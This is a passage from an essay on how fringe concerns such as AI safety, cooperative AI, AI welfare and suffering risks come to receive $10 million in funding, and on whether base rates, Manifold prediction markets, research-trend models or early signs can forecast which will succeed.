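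The elite approach has brought benefits too. Campos and Schiff credit the field's close ties to industry for the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of the leading companies signed. They compare these ties to a close friendship between environmentalists and oil executives, and note that they may discourage funders from supporting anything too hostile to the companies. They add that the field failed to ally with researchers on AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and would seem more natural partners than the companies.

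A few well-placed people created cooperative AI's foundation within five months, faster than any mass movement could have, and its funders then had great influence over what happened next. Small donors can replace large funders only if there are many of them. The Center for Reducing Suffering relies on individual gifts and has remained tiny.

Public support matters most for slowing AI development, because a slowdown would cost the companies money and give investors nothing to invest in. The October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence had over 50,000 signatories, while the first Earth Day, in April 1970, reportedly involved 20 million people. Muehlhauser points out that Earth Day would have been enormous even if that figure were three times too high. But a mass movement's achievements can also be accidental. The American law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental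 effects of major projects became one of environmentalists' strongest tools, even though their main organisations played almost no part in passing it.

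## Whether the emergence of a funded cause can be predicted

Even the people who start a field can misjudge its future. The founders of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, expected it to employ at most four or five people. Co-founder Daniel Callahan later called the speed of its growth astounding, in a memoir that Muehlhauser quotes. Muehlhauser thinks the early funders of bioethics did the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much came of them.

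A forecaster could try to predict whether a particular fringe concern will ever become a funded cause, when it will, or which of a hundred such concerns will be next. Knowing how often similar concerns were funded helps with the first question. Predicting the year also requires guessing when a willing funder will appear, and a forecaster can identify the next funded cause only if it is already on their list of candidates.

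### What a common feature is worth

Selecting on the outcome misleads forecasters as well as historians. Suppose that 8 of 100 candidate concerns become funded causes. Seven of those 8 had a dedicated organisation beforehand, but so did 23 of the 92 that were never funded. A historian who studies only the 8 successes will find that 88% had an organisation. A forecaster, who doesn't yet know which concerns will succeed, sees 30 with an organisation, of which only 7 will be funded, so each has about a 23% chance.

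Knowing that a concern has an organisation still helps, because it raises the estimated chance of success from 8% to 23%. The absence of one is even more informative, since only one of the 70 concerns without an organisation succeeds, and a forecaster can rule out most of that group with some confidence. But a forecaster who picked 8 of the other 30 at random would expect to get about two right.

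Several signs together could, in theory, predict success better than one. The odds of success start at 8 to 92. In the example, successful concerns are 3.5 times as likely as unsuccessful ones to have an organisation (87.5% against 25%), so having one raises the odds to 7 to 23, a chance of about 23%. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 52%, and a third to about 79%. This calculation works only if the signs are unrelated. In the real cases they usually aren't, because one factor often brings about the next, so multiplying them together may count the effect of a single grant three times.

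Timing is harder still to predict. Suppose a concern has a 5% chance of being funded in any given year. Half of all such concerns would be funded within 14 years, but a tenth would be funded within about two, and another tenth would still be waiting after 45. Even a forecaster who knew the yearly odds could therefore say very little about the date. The real delays between a first organisation and $10 million also varied widely, from nothing to fourteen and a half years. The date is easier to predict once funders are seriously interested, since most of those who reached that point acted within about a year and a half.

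### Sempere's list of candidates

To estimate a base rate, the share of similar candidates that succeed, a forecaster needs a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. The best one available is *Big List of Cause Candidates* (Sempere, 2020), by the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere. He searched the titles of about 4,000 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum for words such as "neglected" and "new cause", followed up related tags, and ended up with 99 numbered entries, including cryonics, pain relief for farm animals and getting rid of email. He and a colleague thought they might later use the list to predict which ideas would still look promising after proper research, but they hadn't done so when a new edition came out in 2022.

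There seems to be no published follow-up of which entries later received funding, so any base rate is a rough estimate. About half the entries, such as climate change, COVID-19 and malnutrition, weren't fringe concerns in 2020, because governments, companies or large charities were already spending far more than $10 million on them. That leaves around fifty entries.

At least one of the fifty has clearly succeeded. Progress studies, the study of what makes science and economies advance, had hardly any institutions in 2020. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy alone had given more than $10 million to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in that area, according to Wagner. Two others on Sempere's list probably count. Preventing lasting totalitarianism is close to the cause people now call extreme power concentration, and research on consciousness overlaps with AI welfare.

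Three successes out of fifty in about six years is a rate of 6%. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody has checked most of the other entries. Invertebrate welfare may be one of the near misses. Eevee (2024) asked other forum users for figures in *How much funding do invertebrate welfare organizations get?*, and one listed grants to the Shrimp Welfare Project that come to about $2.7 million. Several other groups work on the same subject. If the list contains six to nine successes, the base rate is between 12% and 18%. The 8% in the invented example is therefore realistic, but the evidence only supports a range of about 5% to 20%.

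The list is a much worse guide to the next funded cause. It had no entry for cooperative AI, which received its $15 million less than five months after Sempere published. It also had no entry for suffering risks, although the Center on Long-Term Risk had been running for seven years. Sempere did recommend the essays of Brian Tomasik, one of the center's early researchers, but under animal welfare. Interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations are missing too, but that is less serious because he directed readers to the forum's separate collection on AI alignment and didn't try to split that subject up.

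These gaps are little evidence of carelessness, since Sempere wrote at the time that completeness was "a fool's errand" for one person. But a forecaster who starts from a list effectively gives no chance to anything missing from it, and Sempere's list lacked at least two of the AI concerns that soon received funding.

### Twenty markets on Manifold

In November 2023, Wagner drew on Sempere's list to open twenty prediction markets on the website Manifold, each about a possible new cause. Manifold's users write questions and bet play money on the answers, and the price of a "yes" works as an estimate of its probability. Most of Wagner's markets are about whether the cause will get $10 million from funders close to effective altruism before 2030.

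Wagner will decide the results himself by adding up published grants. According to Manifold's *Will S-risk prevention get $10m+ from EA funders before 2030?*, a grant counts only if suffering risks are its main motivation, so general AI safety work is excluded even if it would reduce those risks. The question about mass activism excludes indirect support, such as a large foundation's leader giving personal money to a campaign and hinting on a blog that the foundation approved.

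These are the prices for the markets closest to AI.

| Will it get $10 million? | Price |
|---|---|
| Mass activism for AI regulation, such as the protest group PauseAI | 71% in February 2025; 71% in May 2026 |
| Research on digital sentience or the nature of consciousness | 67% in April 2025; 69% in May 2026 |
| Countering AI propaganda | 60% in May 2026 |
| Preventing suffering risks | 67% in September 2024; 60% in October 2025 |
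| Preventing stable totalitarianism | 54% in July 2025 |
| Brain emulation (copying a mind into a computer) or cryonics | 36% in April 2025; 36% in May 2026 |
| Work motivated by aliens, simulation arguments or acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't affect each other) | 15% in December 2025; 15% in May 2026 |

The latest prices add up to 3.65, so traders expect three or four of these seven concerns to succeed, which is several times the rate on Sempere's list. Part of the difference is reasonable, because Wagner chose candidates that already looked promising and philanthropists have much more money than they had in 2020.

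The prices also come from very few traders. Only 21 people had traded on digital sentience by May 2026, and 7 on stable totalitarianism by July 2025. Another of the twenty, Manifold's *Will civilizational-preservation bunkers get $10m+ from EA funders before 2030?*, was at 80% with six traders. One more trader and about 50 more units of play money lowered it to 65%. According to the EA Forum, users could once turn 100 units into a $1 donation to charity, so a bet worth about 50 cents moved the forecast by 15 points. Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price if they must wait until 2030 to be paid.

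The answers to some of the questions depend more on definitions than on events. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours said it knew of nobody whose work focused entirely on the problem, but guessed that between $10 million and $100 million went to somewhat related work. Depending on the definition, the concern had either no staff or more than enough money to qualify. Wagner's rules count lobbying for legal changes that make a coup less likely, so some recent work on AI-enabled coups could qualify even though its funders call it something else. Total funding for digital sentience has probably passed $10 million, but the largest known gift came from The Navigation Fund, and Wagner will have to judge whether that fund is close enough to effective altruism to count.

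The activism price is the most surprising of the seven. PauseAI says it has operated on about $600,000 since it started in 2023. The answer would be yes only if funders became far more willing to pay for protest or Wagner counted money for other campaigns.

These forecasts can't be scored until the grants are added up in 2030, and even then the score will be only weak evidence of forecasting skill. If each of the twenty causes had a 50% chance, the number of successes would fall between 6 and 14 about 95% of the time, so a result of 8 or 12 would be compatible with both good and mediocre forecasting. The causes also depend on many of the same funders, so a good or bad year for one large foundation could change the outcome of several markets at once.

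A shorter contest would let traders learn from their mistakes. Manifold once ran one on Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes, an essay competition for ideas about what to fund. According to *Prediction tournament*, Manifold's announcement, traders had to pick the four winners from 151 submissions, and the best 20 traders shared $1,000. A submission chosen at random had less than a 3% chance of being a winner. But such a contest measures how well traders know the judges' taste, and a winning essay may still attract no grants.

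### Hit songs and research topics

Prediction may face a more fundamental problem than thin markets. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds published an experiment on how songs become popular. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

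The researchers measured each song's appeal by the choices of people who saw no download counts. In the eight worlds, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects grew when the website listed songs in order of downloads. A song that ranked 26th for appeal came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song of middling appeal could finish at almost any rank.

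Funders and campaigners also watch each other. Dozens of organisations joined the campaign against autonomous weapons after Human Rights Watch committed itself, and Karnofsky took AI risk more seriously partly because of who else took it seriously. If concerns spread as the songs did, a very weak one will probably fail, but small accidents may decide which of many respectable ones succeeds. Studying the concerns themselves would then not be enough to predict which one.

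The comparison is limited because the experiment involved thousands of people making free choices in a few minutes, whereas a handful of funders make most of the decisions about AI concerns and often investigate for months. Funding could therefore be more predictable, because a forecaster can read what those few people write and ask them what they are considering. But it could be less predictable, because one person's change of job or city may matter a great deal. The experiment also ran the same market eight times, while the real events happened only once, so nobody can tell how often AI safety would have found a funder if Karnofsky had stayed in New York in 2013.

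Forecasts of research topics have been more successful, though they address a narrower question. Mario Krenn and colleagues (2023) built a network of over 64,000 concepts from more than 143,000 papers on AI, linking any two concepts that had appeared in the same paper. They compared ten ways of predicting which unlinked pairs researchers would connect in the following years. The best methods used carefully chosen features of the network, such as how many links each concept already had, and beat systems that found useful patterns on their own.

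This shows that the next steps of research can be partly predicted from published work. But the method relies on concepts already in the literature, where the phrase "AI welfare" would hardly have appeared in 2013. Two concepts appearing together in one paper is also a far smaller event than a funder committing $10 million.

Simple trends in paper counts would have misled forecasters at important moments. In the LessWrong dataset, projecting the average yearly growth in interpretability papers from 2020 to 2022 would have given about 300 papers in 2025, and projecting the slower growth of 2022 alone would have given about 130. The actual number was 657.

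### Signs that come too late

A sign is useful only if it appears before the money does, and many of the best signs don't. The Cooperative AI Foundation was announced together with its endowment, so its existence gave no warning of the funding. An outsider might have noticed the research agenda that Macroscopic's future advisers published in 2019, but they didn't start advising Macroscopic until 2021, the year it committed the money.

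Having a champion inside a funder separates the funded concerns from the others better than most factors, but it is usually the last sign that outsiders see. In Karnofsky's case, the public evidence was misleading. In 2012 the best public evidence of his opinion was a long essay on why people shouldn't give money to the Singularity Institute. A careful forecaster who had correctly identified him as the person who would matter most would probably have predicted that he would never fund AI safety on a large scale. Three years later his organisation made its first AI safety grant.

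His essay did contain a clue, his promise to look further into risks to humanity's survival. But in 2012 that promise was a brief concession in a long criticism, and funders make many such promises that don't lead to funding, so the clue is easier to recognize now than it was then.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can also affect the outcome. Wagner hoped that a high price in his market for a cause with little current work would encourage somebody to start a project in it. If that happens, the market may turn out to be right partly because people believed it. This would count as success for Wagner, who was trying to help good causes grow, but it makes the prices weaker evidence that funding can be predicted.

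Someone could exploit this by pushing up the price of a favourite cause. *Against prediction markets*, a forum essay, reports that one trader lost millions in 2012 by betting repeatedly on Mitt Romney to win the American presidential election, and explains that the trader wanted the published odds to influence voters. Distorting Wagner's markets would cost far less, as the bunker bet shows. There is currently little reason to try, because there is no sign that a large funder consults these markets.

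Sempere's list hasn't had much visible influence on large funders either. Sempere (2023), in *Interim Update on QURI's Work on EA Cause Area Candidates*, named a few possible users, including Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism used the original post in its handbook. Sempere doubted that Open Philanthropy used the list, and had come to think getting it to people who could act on it was probably as important as keeping it up to date. The list is a reasonably clean test of whether funding can be predicted, because it probably didn't cause much of the funding that followed.

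Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by predicting what would happen if a grant were made. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* estimate how particular AI safety groups would fare at different levels of funding. For AI Digest, which runs the AI Village project, the forecasters concluded that survival wasn't in doubt at any of those levels, because Coefficient Giving and rich individuals already supported it. A donor can use a forecast like that without making it wrong, but it doesn't predict whether anyone will give the money.

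### A changing set of payers

Past cases are a good guide only if the same kinds of people are still making the decisions. Someone studying AI funding in early 2022 would have watched a few philanthropists and the frontier labs, and missed the British government, which announced £100 million in 2023. They might also have expected a lot from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed before the end of 2022.

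When Coefficient Giving took its new name, it also reorganised its giving, which had depended mainly on one couple's fortune, into 13 thematic funds that several donors can support. That might help a concern that interests some other rich person, but a concern that falls between the themes could be left with no fund responsible for it. A year is too short to tell which effect is stronger.

The largest change may come from the employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who are considering philanthropy. They know the technology well, but most have no record as donors, so past grants are almost no guide to their preferences. If they give generously, many more concerns should pass $10 million in funding than the 5% to 20% on Sempere's list would suggest. A shortage of people who can vet projects will slow this, and concerns that threaten the donors' own companies may receive less money than the rest.

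Much of this new wealth also depends on the value of a few AI companies. A fall in their shares would shrink the budgets for AI welfare, power concentration and most other AI concerns at the same time, whatever their merits. A forecaster who treats those concerns as independent will be too confident about how many of them succeed.
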